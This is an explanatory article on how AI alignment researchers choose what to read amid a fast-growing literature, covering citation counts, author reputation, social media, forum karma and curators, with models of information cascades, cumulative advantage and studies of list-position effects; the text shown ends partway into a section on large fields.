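# How AI Alignment Researchers Use Social Signals to Choose What to Read

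## The volume of AI safety research and how researchers choose what to read

AI alignment research aims to develop machine intelligence that brings about good outcomes for people and avoids harmful ones. AI safety is a broader term that also covers misuse, attacks on models and the monitoring of systems already in use. Researchers use both terms loosely, so most counts of the literature mix the two. Nobody in the field can read everything published, so researchers triage papers, quickly deciding which to read, skim or skip. They often use proxy signals to guess whether a paper is worth their time. These are facts about the paper other than its content, such as its citation count or its authors' employer.

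### Where alignment research appears

Much AI safety research first appears as a preprint, a paper posted publicly before peer review, usually on the server arXiv. Volunteer moderators screen arXiv submissions but do not peer-review them. Researchers also submit many of these papers to the three large machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which accept 20 to 30 per cent of submissions.

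Researchers also publish on internet forums. LessWrong is a general discussion site with a large readership in AI safety, and the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, is a curated site for alignment research alone. Readers vote on posts, and each post shows a weighted vote total called karma. AI companies also publish on their own websites, and some of that material never reaches arXiv. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers built by following references. A commenter recommended adding Transformer Circuits, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers (who study the internal workings of models) post monthly updates and web versions of papers with extra results.

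In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) mapped the channels where alignment research appeared as of March 2022. They collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, 707 alignment papers from arXiv, 1,326 pieces from blogs and personal websites, 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 manuscripts not on arXiv and 23 books. Forum posts outnumbered arXiv papers by about three to one, though a post is usually shorter than a paper.

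They then used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects, and used these to sort the forum posts and arXiv papers into five clusters. Theoretical work, which covered the conceptual foundations of alignment, human values and AI governance, appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum. Applied work on trained agents and language models appeared mostly on arXiv. So a researcher who followed only one of the two in 2022 missed most of either the theoretical or the applied work.

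Most researchers had published fewer than five articles, while six had published more than 60. Stuart Armstrong wrote or co-wrote 154 of the 988 articles in the cluster on foundations. A reader could keep up with that literature fairly well by following a handful of people.

Kirchner and colleagues compiled their list of arXiv papers from existing bibliographies, papers mentioned in a newsletter and their own additions. The number of papers on the list dropped steeply after 2019, while the forum kept growing. Suspecting that they had missed papers, they trained a classifier to recognise alignment research and ran it over arXiv's AI category. Once they included the papers it found, alignment research on arXiv grew as fast as forum posts. The classifier was imperfect (it scored 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so some of the added papers probably do not belong. Even so,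 hand-compiled lists were missing a good deal of recent work, at a time when the whole field produced a few hundred items a year.

### How fast the literature is growing

Kirchner and colleagues counted fewer than 20 articles on the forum and arXiv combined in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022. To show what has happened since, the table gives the number of main-conference papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and how many of them were on AI safety. A language model classified every paper from its title and abstract.

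| Year | On AI safety | All main-conference papers | Safety papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 3 |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 7 |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 7 |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 10 |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 15 |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 42 |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 61 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 83 |

The conferences more than quadrupled in size over the period, while the number of safety papers grew 111-fold. Reading the 999 papers from 2026 at an hour each would take about 25 working weeks. That count excludes NeurIPS, workshops, preprints that no conference accepted, and everything on the forums.

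Most of the growth has come from people outside the field's established institutions. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text had one. The matching missed perhaps a tenth of such links. Even allowing for these, a reader who follows only the known organisations, programmes and funders would now miss roughly five in six conference papers on safety.

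The size of the literature depends heavily on who defines it. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University uses a much broader definition of AI safety and counts 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation. That was 21 per cent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The three conferences accepted 585 safety papers in the same six years. Few alignment researchers would regard most of the articles in ETO's broader count as part of their field, but keyword searches still return them.

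Monthly submissions to arXiv, across all the sciences it covers, rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of a new limit on submissions. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Boboris attributes part of the rise to AI tools that speed up research and writing. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that computer science submissions grew by 36.5 per cent in the first ten months of 2026 over the same months of 2025, and Avasthi (2026) puts the growth of the AI category at more than sixfold in two years. Kirchner and colleagues found most of arXiv's alignment papers in that category, so people who browse it for alignment work are browsing the part of the server that has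 grown most.

arXiv's new limit took effect on 1 October 2026. It allows each submitter two submissions per calendar month and three active ones at a time, and rejected papers count. October nevertheless brought a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One reason may be that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors. When arXiv announced the rule, the science blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get round it by taking turns to submit. Submissions might have risen faster without the limit, so one month is too short to judge whether it works, but the number of papers readers face has not fallen so far.

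### How researchers say they keep up

No published survey seems to have asked alignment researchers how they discover the papers they read. The evidence on their habits is anecdotal.

The closest substitute is *Results for a survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research* (jacquesthibs, 2022), which reports a questionnaire that 22 people answered in spring 2022. About half of them published mainly on the Alignment Forum. They complained of too many papers and posts, trouble finding the relevant ones, and a worsening signal-to-noise ratio. One respondent skipped most Alignment Forum posts and preferred to "focus most on a few people that I know". Another worried that AI writing assistants would lead to so many posts that readers would notice fewer good ideas from outsiders and novices. The 22 volunteers were a small sample even of the field at the time, and the questionnaire was meant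 to guide software design.

Larger surveys exist, but they cover wider populations and so are less relevant to alignment researchers. *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (2021) includes a survey of scientists in general on how they first learned of papers they later cited. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Sixty-four per cent named a database search such as Google Scholar, 25 per cent another paper's reference list, 14 per cent personal acquaintance with the author, 10 per cent a colleague and 5 per cent a talk or class. The personal routes were less common, but they were the most strongly associated with how much a paper influenced respondents and how well they knew it.

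The dominance of database search in those figures doesn't show how people triage new papers, because people often search a database when they already know what they want, such as a reference to support a sentence. The question also didn't offer social media as an answer. A survey of arXiv's users had the same gap. Most of them reached preprints through Google, Google Scholar or arXiv's own homepage, but they had no way to answer "Twitter".

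Soliman, Kang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 scholars, mostly in human-computer interaction, for *Mitigating Barriers to Public Social Interaction with Meronymous Communication*. Junior scholars valued the paper recommendations they came across on social media but hesitated to ask for any in public because they feared looking uninformed. If alignment researchers behave the same way, public recommendations come disproportionately from senior people.

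The alignment community's accounts of how its members find reading material are informal. One writer who reviewed the field's literature described the process in a reply on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The writer checked the websites of safety organisations and certain authors, followed citations backwards from recent papers and forwards from well-known ones, asked organisations what else to read, subscribed to Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*, and came across the rest on Facebook and Twitter. The questioner called arXiv a "morass". Another reader on the same forum checks Twitter, an AI news digest and private Slack and Signal groups on most days, and follows LessWrong and the EA Forum through audio feeds that carry only posts with at least 30 karma. This person reads about a fifth of the items they save for later, and probably misses several things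 of real interest each week.

People who replied to the LessWrong question *What are the best non-LW places to read on alignment* recommended Twitter accounts, podcasts and Substack newsletters. Hardly any of them described going through a complete list of new papers. Sebastian Raschka did something close to that outside alignment, as a moderator of arXiv's machine learning category from 2018 to 2021. In *Keeping Up With AI Research And News*, he recalls reading, several times a week, the titles of the 100 to 300 manuscripts that arrived each day. Interesting papers were easy to find, but he had a hard time deciding which ones to skip.

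Some people in the field think their colleagues read too much. In *Consume less AI safety news*, Dahlgren writes that it is common for people in the community, including Dahlgren, to follow all the leading researchers on Twitter, listen to podcasts on the way to work and read LessWrong before bed, without ever studying anything closely enough to form their own view. Shah raised the problem of volume earlier, in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, by asking subscribers how to deal with the growing amount of safety research.

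These accounts come from people who write about their reading habits on forums. These people probably rely on forums and newsletters more than a professor who has written a few safety papers does, so the accounts are good evidence that the habits exist, but not of how common each one is.

### What readers infer from each signal

Five kinds of signal recur in these accounts.

Readers infer from a high citation count that other researchers found the work useful enough to build on, or at least to mention. But citations take months or years to accumulate, and Chen and colleagues point out that a technique in language model research can be out of date within a few months. By the time the count is informative, the idea may already have been absorbed or replaced.

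Readers can see who wrote a paper and where they work on the day it appears. A reader who sees a well-known laboratory or a respected senior author infers that competent people worked on the paper with adequate computing resources, and perhaps that they would not risk their reputations on careless work. Chen and colleagues rely on this last argument for their software, which ranks new preprints by topic and author reputation. They treat a track record as a reason to expect good work on average over many papers, but not as enough to judge any single paper.

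Social media posts are the next fastest signal, often appearing within days. When someone a reader trusts shares a paper, the reader infers that a knowledgeable person looked at it and thought it worth sharing. But the reader usually can't tell how carefully that person read it before posting. *Position* (2024), a paper about influencers who share machine learning research on X, presents them as a constructive response to the volume of papers.

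Readers of LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum take high karma to mean that many members of a community with similar concerns approved of a post. Those members may have approved because they found the argument sound, or because they enjoyed the post or agreed with it, and the karma total does not distinguish between these reasons.

Finally, some people and newsletters act as curators, selecting papers for many readers. A newsletter's subscriber infers that the curator looked through far more papers than the subscriber could and kept the best. Where it holds, this is the strongest of the five inferences, because it rests on a comparison between papers. But it depends on which papers the curator saw. Shah drew material for the *Alignment Newsletter* from other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a tool for filtering new preprints. A subscriber who saw a paper first on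 Twitter and then in the newsletter might have counted the same recommendation twice.

### What counts as distortion

Researchers cannot read all 999 papers from two conferences, so they need some shortcut for choosing. A good one leads them to the papers they would have chosen after reading them all. Distortion is the difference between the attention ideas receive and the attention they would receive if readers judged the work itself. Nobody can observe the second amount, so a claim of distortion has to rest on evidence about three narrower questions.

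1. Does the signal track quality? Answering this quality test takes a measure of quality that does not itself depend on attention, such as the scores of reviewers who do not know the authors' names, or success in replication. Many studies use later citations instead, which causes trouble. Chen and colleagues tested their system on 10,386 new papers and found that those with a confirmed author from a catalogue of established researchers were twice as likely to reach the top tenth in early citations. Established researchers may write better papers. Readers may also cite famous people more readily, and the result would look the same.

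2. Does the signal move attention when quality is held fixed? The cleanest evidence for this attention test is an experiment in which chance decides which papers get the signal, for example which ones a popular account shares. Where nobody has run such an experiment, researchers compare each promoted paper with a matched control, a paper similar in venue, year, topic and authors that nobody promoted. Matching leaves a gap, since whoever promoted the paper may have seen merit in it that none of those characteristics records.

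3. Does the signal favour some subjects over others? The subject test compares research areas. If curators share work on language models more readily than equally good work on mathematical foundations, the balance of attention between the two areas shifts, even if every single paper that they share deserves its readers.

A social signal can draw more followers to some areas of safety research than the work merits only if it affects what researchers read, and if the extra attention falls unevenly across subjects for reasons other than quality. If karma measured quality badly but nobody consulted it, it would do no harm. If a famous employer doubled a paper's readership in every area alike, unknown authors would lose readers to well-known ones. That would be an unfair distortion, but interpretability would not gain readers relative to governance.

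## Why a signal can help one reader and mislead a field

A reader who uses a weak signal to choose papers does much better than one who picks at random. But if every reader uses the same signal, they all make the same mistakes, and the field can overlook good work that any one of them might otherwise have found.

### What one reader gains from a weak signal

Suppose that the quality of papers and the signal both follow bell curves, and that the correlation between them is r (technically, that the two are jointly normal). At r = 0 the signal carries no information about quality, and at r = 1 it ranks papers perfectly. A paper's expected quality is then r times its signal, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. So if a reader takes only the papers with the highest signal, their average quality will be

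r × i,

where i, the selection intensity, is the average signal of the chosen papers. It depends only on how selective the reader is: 1.40 for the top 20 per cent of papers and 2.06 for the top 5 per cent.

If a signal has a correlation of 0.4 with paper quality (an illustrative figure, not a measurement of any real signal), the top 5 per cent of papers ranked by that signal are on average about 0.8 standard deviations better than the average paper, and roughly four in five of them are above average. Such a signal accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation in quality, so anyone who checked it paper by paper would often find it wrong. It is still well worth using when the alternative is 25 weeks of reading.

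The formula assumes that the correlation is as strong among the highest-ranked papers as among the rest, which may not be true. Once authors know which signal readers use, they have a reason to raise it without improving the paper, and the top papers will include those whose authors did this best.

### When everyone uses the same signal

Suppose a reader has time for 50 of 1,000 new papers and takes the 50 with the highest signal. If r is again 0.4, the reader will find about nine of the 50 best papers and miss the other 41. Random choice would find two or three.

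If nine more readers use the same signal, all ten read the same 50 papers and miss the same 41 of the 50 best. If each instead uses a different signal, equally accurate but with independent errors, each reader's list is as good on average as before, but together the ten find about 43 of the 50 best papers and can tell each other about them. So a reader has no selfish reason to avoid the popular signal, but the field misses many of the best papers when everyone uses it. Real signals are neither identical nor independent, so the actual loss lies somewhere between these two cases.

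How much a reader can learn from other people's opinions also depends on whether those opinions are independent. The average of ten independent opinions, each with a correlation of 0.4 with quality, has a correlation of 0.81, while ten copies of one opinion still have a correlation of 0.4. Weatherall and O'Connor (2023), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, mention the philosopher Kevin Zollman's argument that conforming can improve a person's beliefs because it is a rough way of pooling independent data. But someone who sees ten recommendations for a paper often can't tell whether ten people read it or one person read it and nine passed the recommendation on.

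### How early attention compounds

Cumulative advantage is the process by which work that already has attention gains more because of that attention. The sociologist Robert Merton called it the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's Gospel that promises more to those who already have. He wanted to explain why eminent scientists receive more recognition than unknown ones for similar work. Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who studied the growth of science, had noticed the same pattern in citations between papers. In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, Price (1976) modeled it mathematically, with each success raising the chance of another and a lack of success not lowering it. The model produces a very uneven distribution, like those common in citation data.

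The Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory, shows how much of this unevenness can come from luck. In the model, two equally good papers start with one citation each, and each paper's chance of getting the next citation equals its share of the citations so far. Both papers have an even chance of getting the first new citation. If paper A gets it, A has two citations to B's one, and a two-in-three chance of getting the next.

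The probability that A gets both of the first two new citations is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. B has the same chance of getting both, which leaves 1/3 for one each. Any particular order in which A gets k of n new citations has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so every value of k from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). In the long run, A's share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. There is an even chance that one paper ends up with at least three quarters of the citations, and a one-in-ten chance that one ends up with at least 95 per cent. If 100 citers had instead chosen by tossing a coin, the chance of either paper getting 75 or more would be below one in a million.

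The first few citations cause most of the imbalance. If people had read both papers carefully at the start and given each of them ten citations on merit, the chance that one would later have at least three quarters of the total would fall from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. A difference in quality corrects the imbalance only slowly. Suppose paper A is better, and each of its citations attracts new ones at a rate 20 per cent higher than each of B's. A will eventually pull ahead, but after 1,000 citations B is still ahead in roughly a quarter of cases, and few papers ever receive that many.

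The same arithmetic would apply to two research areas if a newcomer's chance of joining each were proportional to the number of people already working in it. Newcomers also look at funding, jobs and the problems themselves, so the urn shows only that one area can grow much larger than the other even if they have equal merit.

### How a run of copying starts

In the urn model, people copy without thinking. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that a group can go wrong even when each member reasons perfectly. In one example, two journals have already rejected a paper. A third referee who learns of this and knows that no referee judges perfectly has good reason to lean towards rejection too.

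Their model applies to any yes-or-no choice. In the case of reading, people decide one after another whether to recommend a paper that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private impression of the paper that is right 70 per cent of the time. Each also sees the earlier decisions, but not the impressions behind them.

1. The first person follows their own impression.
2. The second person can work out the first one's impression from the decision. If their own impression agrees, they make the same choice. If it conflicts, the two cancel out, and the second person tosses a coin.
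3. If the first two made different choices, the third person learns nothing from them and is in the same position as the first. If both recommended the paper, the third recommends it too, even with a bad impression of it, because the two earlier decisions outweigh one impression.

From then on, nobody's decision reveals anything about their own impression. The fourth person knows no more than the third did and makes the same choice, as does everyone afterwards. This is an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices instead of acting on their own judgement. With these numbers, a cascade has started after two people in 79 per cent of cases, and after ten people in 99.96 per cent.

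Writing p for the accuracy of a private impression, Bikhchandani and colleagues derived the probability that the cascade eventually settles on the wrong answer:

(2 − p)(1 − p) / 2(1 − p + p²).

At p = 0.7 this is 0.39/1.58, or about 25 per cent. So the group is right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for one person acting alone. Adding more people doesn't improve this, because even a thousand recommendations at the end of a cascade carry hardly more information than the first two or three. A majority vote among 11 people who had not seen one another's choices would be right 92 per cent of the time.

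A cascade is also fragile, because it rests on so little information that a single piece of public evidence, such as a failed replication, can reverse it. It depends on people seeing one another's choices but not the reasons for them. If they could also see one another's impressions, a long enough run of contrary impressions would change the group's choice. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review by the same authors with Omer Tamuz, describes how learning from others can pool information efficiently or block learning altogether.

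Unlike the people in this model, some researchers read the paper closely and say publicly what is wrong with it. The model fits best during triage, when researchers have seen only a title, an abstract and a count of likes.

### The Music Lab experiment

To show that popularity depends partly on luck, one would have to rerun history several times with the same works and compare the winners. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download any of 48 songs by unknown bands.

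The experimenters randomly assigned each person to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, people saw only the names of the songs and bands. In the social condition, they also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The social condition was divided into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. The experimenters measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent condition.

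The team did this in two experiments. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people in the social condition saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made the counts much harder to ignore.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight social worlds than in the independent one, in both experiments, and the inequality was greater in the second. That alone would not prove distortion, because the counts might simply have helped people find the best songs faster. But in that case the eight worlds should have agreed on the winners, and they didn't. A song's share of downloads varied more between social worlds than between random halves of the independent group, and it varied more still when the list was in order of popularity. (The order of a list matters for papers too: those that happen to appear near the top of arXiv's daily announcement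 collect more citations.)

Better songs still did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs varied most in their share of downloads, and the middling songs varied most in rank. If the same is true of papers, popularity is reasonably good at screening out very bad work but poor at ranking the large middle group.

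A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether a false signal could become true. In this study of 12,207 people, the experimenters inverted the songs' popularity ranking and showed it to new participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. In another experiment, adding a random first vote to online comments also raised their later scores.

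Music Lab is strong evidence on the attention test, which measures whether a signal moves attention when quality is held fixed, because it assigned listeners at random to see different counts. It is weaker evidence about research. There is no fact about whether a listener is right to like a song, while a paper can contain an error that a careful reader will find. But a song takes a few minutes to try and a paper takes far longer, so readers of papers have more reason to rely on the count. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets than in their experiment, which had no advertising and did not let participants discuss the songs.

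### Whether researchers can hear too much from one another

Zollman (2007) took the worry about shared errors further, arguing in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that a scientific community can do better when its members know less about each other's results. The paper starts with four medical researchers who must choose between an established treatment and a new one. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both tests happen to come out slightly against it.

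When everybody hears both results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 0.46. All four go back to the old treatment, and since work on the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one, nobody discovers the mistake. With Zollman's numbers, this happens 16 per cent of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, their estimate would have stayed at about 0.56 and they would have run another test.

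Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. In a ring, each researcher saw the results of two neighbours. A wheel was a ring with one member whose results everyone saw, like a field with a single famous laboratory. In a complete network, everyone saw all the results. The ring settled on the better treatment most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six researchers. In these, reliability fell as the total number of connections rose, because a run of bad luck then reached everybody at once. Having one prominent member did no particular harm.

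*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with other settings and found that the benefit of a sparse network mostly disappeared. Zollman had made the two options almost identical, with success rates of 50 and 50.1 per cent. In groups of ten researchers making 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better option's rate was 51 per cent, and to nothing at 52.5 per cent. Larger groups also benefited less from a sparse network. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the ring always found the better option but took 1,977 rounds on average, while the complete network found it 99.12 per cent of the time and took 20.

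Reduced communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the options are nearly equal, the group is small, or each round brings little data. Rosenstock and colleagues also think withholding data is an odd way to deal with a shortage of it. They would rather have some researchers stubbornly keep exploring the less popular option, or have everyone require stronger evidence before abandoning a theory.

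Experiments with people have had mixed results on whether more connected groups solve problems better. *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models* (Šešelja, 2022) cites two in which less connected groups did better because their members kept trying different approaches, and one from 2012 in which more connected groups did better. In the 2012 experiment, people who copied a solution could still search for a better one. According to a similar explanation described in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), people in such experiments did well in connected groups, when simulated agents had not, because they copied their neighbours only partly and inaccurately, which preserved enough variety. The paper also cites a finding that groups that communicated occasionally could outperform groups in constant contact.

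Šešelja concludes that Zollman's effect requires at least three conditions: the problem is hard, nothing else (such as stubbornness) keeps researchers working on different approaches, and work on one approach reveals nothing about its rivals. Alignment research plausibly meets the first condition, since nobody can yet test a method on the future systems it is meant for. It probably fails the third, because researchers often publish criticisms of rival approaches and test several methods in one paper. It is unclear whether the field meets the second, which is the condition that social signals could affect by drawing people away from unpopular approaches before anyone has tested them properly.

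### Sharing evidence and sharing verdicts

Researchers in Zollman's model share their data, while most proxy signals carry only a judgement. *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (Assaad, 2025) compared sharing data with sharing judgements by simulating groups of ten agents that gathered evidence about a true hypothesis for 100 rounds. Some groups shared their evidence, some averaged their degrees of belief, some told each other only whether they believed the hypothesis, and some did not communicate.

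Sharing evidence worked best when all the agents interpreted it correctly. Averaging worked best when agents had biases and the evidence was weak, because the biases partly cancelled out. Exchanging only yes-or-no verdicts generally did worse than not communicating. A few unlucky early results led some agents to "no" verdicts. These persuaded their neighbours, who repeated them, until the verdicts outweighed the evidence the agents were still collecting.

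Part of that result comes from how Assaad set up the agents, which treated every verdict as new evidence even when a neighbour repeated it round after round. A sensible person would discount the repetition, but they can only do that if they know where a verdict came from, and a like or an upvote rarely includes that information.

A judgement can be useful to others when it conveys how much evidence is behind it. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated a dispute between two old theories of combustion. Eight agents observed how much gas a burning substance took up, which both theories predicted equally well. Another eight observed its change in mass, which favoured the correct theory, based on oxygen. All sixteen started undecided. When the agents shared only what each theory predicted, the gas observers came to prefer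 the wrong theory. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, a number that reflected all the evidence they had accumulated, both groups came to favour the oxygen theory.

Even a direct score of how well a theory fits the data can mislead a community that copies whatever scores highest. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, ran 2,301 simulations in which agents built theories from limited data and copied parts of each other's. The agents could see how well a theory fitted the data collected so far, but not how well it described the simulated world. In communities that strongly preferred to copy successful-looking theories, the worst quarter of theories had a median error of 114, against 168 in communities without that preference. But the best quarter got worse, with a median error of 88 even in the copying communities that were best at recognising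 good theories, against 68 in communities without the preference. Copying removed bad theories, but it also made agents working on the same problem think alike, so they were less likely to improve on the theories they already had.

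## Citation counts

A paper's citation count is the number of later works that include it in their reference lists. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, two free search engines for research papers, collect these lists automatically, match each entry to a paper and show the total with each search result. Google Scholar also uses the count to rank results, along with the text, the author, the place of publication and how recent the citations are. Semantic Scholar lets users sort results by citation count and shows how many of a paper's citations its software classes as highly influential. A high count can therefore move a paper up the results and make it look more important to readers.

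### Who cites a paper, and why

*How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 9,380 authors in 15 academic fields about how much particular references had influenced their work. They rated 17,154 references and said 54 per cent had little or no influence, such as leading them only to add a sentence to the discussion. People also cite papers to give background, to criticise them, to back up a claim with a well-known name, or because a reviewer insisted.

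Highly cited papers tended to have more influence on the papers that cited them. In the preprint of the same study, *Status drives how we cite* (2020), Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated that a reference with one citation had a 6 per cent chance of having had a major influence on the citing paper. The chance was 16 per cent for a reference with 1,000 citations and 21 per cent for one with 10,000. Famous papers may be better, or people may read them more carefully because they are famous.

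*Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (Bao and Teplitskiy, 2023) simulates researchers who read the papers they expect to be best, cite the ones that influence them, and fill the rest of their reference lists with papers that support their argument but didn't influence them. When the simulated researchers left out these extra papers, their citations went to a small, stable set of top papers, and citation counts became a worse guide to quality across the literature as a whole. The result depends on the extra papers being reasonably good, which nobody has measured in alignment research.

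A new paper has no citations until somebody reads it, finishes a paper that cites it and posts that paper. In Teplitskiy's survey, authors had found 58 per cent of their references before a project began or in its early stages, so those citations appeared only when the project was over. Preprints shorten the wait by removing the journal's delay, but they don't reduce the time the research takes.

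### How much early visibility matters

To test whether attention produces citations, researchers need papers that received extra attention for reasons unrelated to their quality. arXiv's daily announcements provide some. During the period that Haque and Ginsparg (2009) studied in *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv*, arXiv listed each weekday's new papers roughly in order of arrival, starting from a deadline at 16:00 US eastern time. The astrophysics list had about 30 papers a day with full abstracts, and a reader saw only the first two without scrolling. The site did not show the order after that day.

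Some authors timed their submissions to reach the top of the list. About five times as many astrophysics papers arrived in the ten minutes after the deadline as in any ten minutes outside the first half-hour. These authors may have been promoting their best work, so comparing the top of the list with the rest would confuse the effect of position with the effect of quality. Haque and Ginsparg therefore treated astrophysics papers from the first ten minutes as deliberately timed, and assumed that authors who submitted more than half an hour after the deadline did not care about position. Some of these later papers still came first, because nobody had submitted earlier that day or because an administrator had removed the paper above.

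The table shows how much higher the median was for papers placed first than for papers lower down. The citation figures cover papers from 2002 to 2004, and Haque and Ginsparg collected the citations in 2008. The download figures cover papers from January 2002 to March 2007 and count only downloads from each paper's first few weeks.

| arXiv area | Citations, all papers listed first | Citations, papers first by chance | Downloads, papers first by chance |
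|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | +83% | +44% | +53% |
| High-energy physics, theory | +50% | +38% | +44% |
| High-energy physics, phenomenology | +100% | +71% | +46% |

Papers that were at the top of a list for one day by luck had 38 to 71 per cent more citations several years later. Papers deliberately timed to get there did better still. In astrophysics they had a median of 20 citations, against 9 for the others. This suggests that authors have a fair idea of which of their papers will do well, although about a tenth of the deliberately timed papers in first place had no more than one citation.

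Time zones could explain part of the pattern. Papers from Asia tended to arrive in the middle of the cycle and had about 30 per cent fewer citations than papers from Europe and North America. *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010) checked this by looking only at European and North American papers. Those that were listed first by chance still had median citation counts of 12 in theory and 13 in phenomenology, compared with 8 and 6 for papers in the middle of the list.

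They also found that papers at the very end of the list had an advantage. One of arXiv's pages showed each day's papers in reverse order, and about 85 per cent of computer scientists who browsed the lists on the web used that page. If position affected AI papers in those years, the last position may therefore have been the best one.

Economics provides a cleaner natural experiment. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) emails a weekly list of new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. For years, the order depended on when staff finished some administrative checks, so authors could not aim for the top spot. The employee who compiled the list said no author had ever asked for it. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) found that papers by star authors were no more likely than others to be listed first. The first paper received 33 per cent more views,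 29 per cent more downloads and 27 per cent more citations than the others in the same week's email.

The citation estimate is imprecise, as the data are consistent with anything from about 1 per cent to more than 50 per cent. The estimates for views and citations were higher in emails with more than 20 papers, as one would expect if readers skim the top of a list and stop. Expertise made little difference, since subscribers with university addresses favoured the first paper almost as much as everyone else. NBER has since randomised the order of the papers.

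Haque and Ginsparg suggest that the extra readers produce a few early citations, which then attract more, much as in the urn model of cumulative advantage. They mention an older study of newspaper coverage that supports this. Research articles that a newspaper reported on gained citations, but articles it picked during a strike, when the stories never reached readers, did not. So the gain came from the publicity rather than from journalists picking better articles. However, a randomised trial in 11 journals found that making articles free to read increased downloads but not citations over the following year. Extra readers may increase citations only if they write papers in the same area.

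An advantage of 30 to 70 per cent is small compared with the gap between an ordinary paper and a famous one, which can have more than a hundred times as many citations. Luck with visibility should therefore matter most when a reader compares papers with similar counts. If one has 40 citations and the other 30, their positions on a list could easily explain the difference.

### How a visible count changes readers' opinions

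The studies of list order show that attention raises citation counts. This creates a feedback loop only if citation counts also affect attention. Teplitskiy and colleagues tested part of this with an experiment inside their survey. They added the paper's citation count and its rank among papers from the same field and year to a random 15 per cent of the questionnaires. All respondents rated the paper's overall quality, validity, significance, generalisability and novelty.

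Seeing the citation count lowered the ratings of papers in the bottom half of the citation ranking on every measure except validity, where the fall was too small to rule out chance. It made no substantial difference to the ratings of papers in the top half. Using a linear fit, Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated that showing counts would lower the perceived quality of about 90 per cent of papers. LSE's *Citation counts reinforce the influence of highly cited papers* (2022), a summary of the study by one of the researchers, reports that readers had found most of the papers in the survey through database searches, which commonly display counts. Many people therefore see the count as they decide what to open.

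The survey offers some evidence that citation counts don't track quality well, which weakens the case for marking down papers with few citations. Respondents who had not seen the counts gave little-cited and highly cited papers similar ratings. But they had chosen to cite all of these papers themselves, which excluded most of the bad ones and probably made the relationship between citations and quality look weaker than it is.

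The experiment is limited because respondents already knew the papers and rated them rather than choosing what to read. Teplitskiy and colleagues suspect that the effect is larger for people seeing a paper for the first time. Only about 15 per cent of the authors they emailed finished the survey. The 15 fields included electrical engineering and telecommunications but not computer science.

### Do large fields get stuck on old papers?

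If overloaded readers rely on citation counts, established papers should gain the most citations in fields with the most to read. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked for this pattern in 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014. The papers came from Web of Science, a commercial database that sorts them into 241 subjects.

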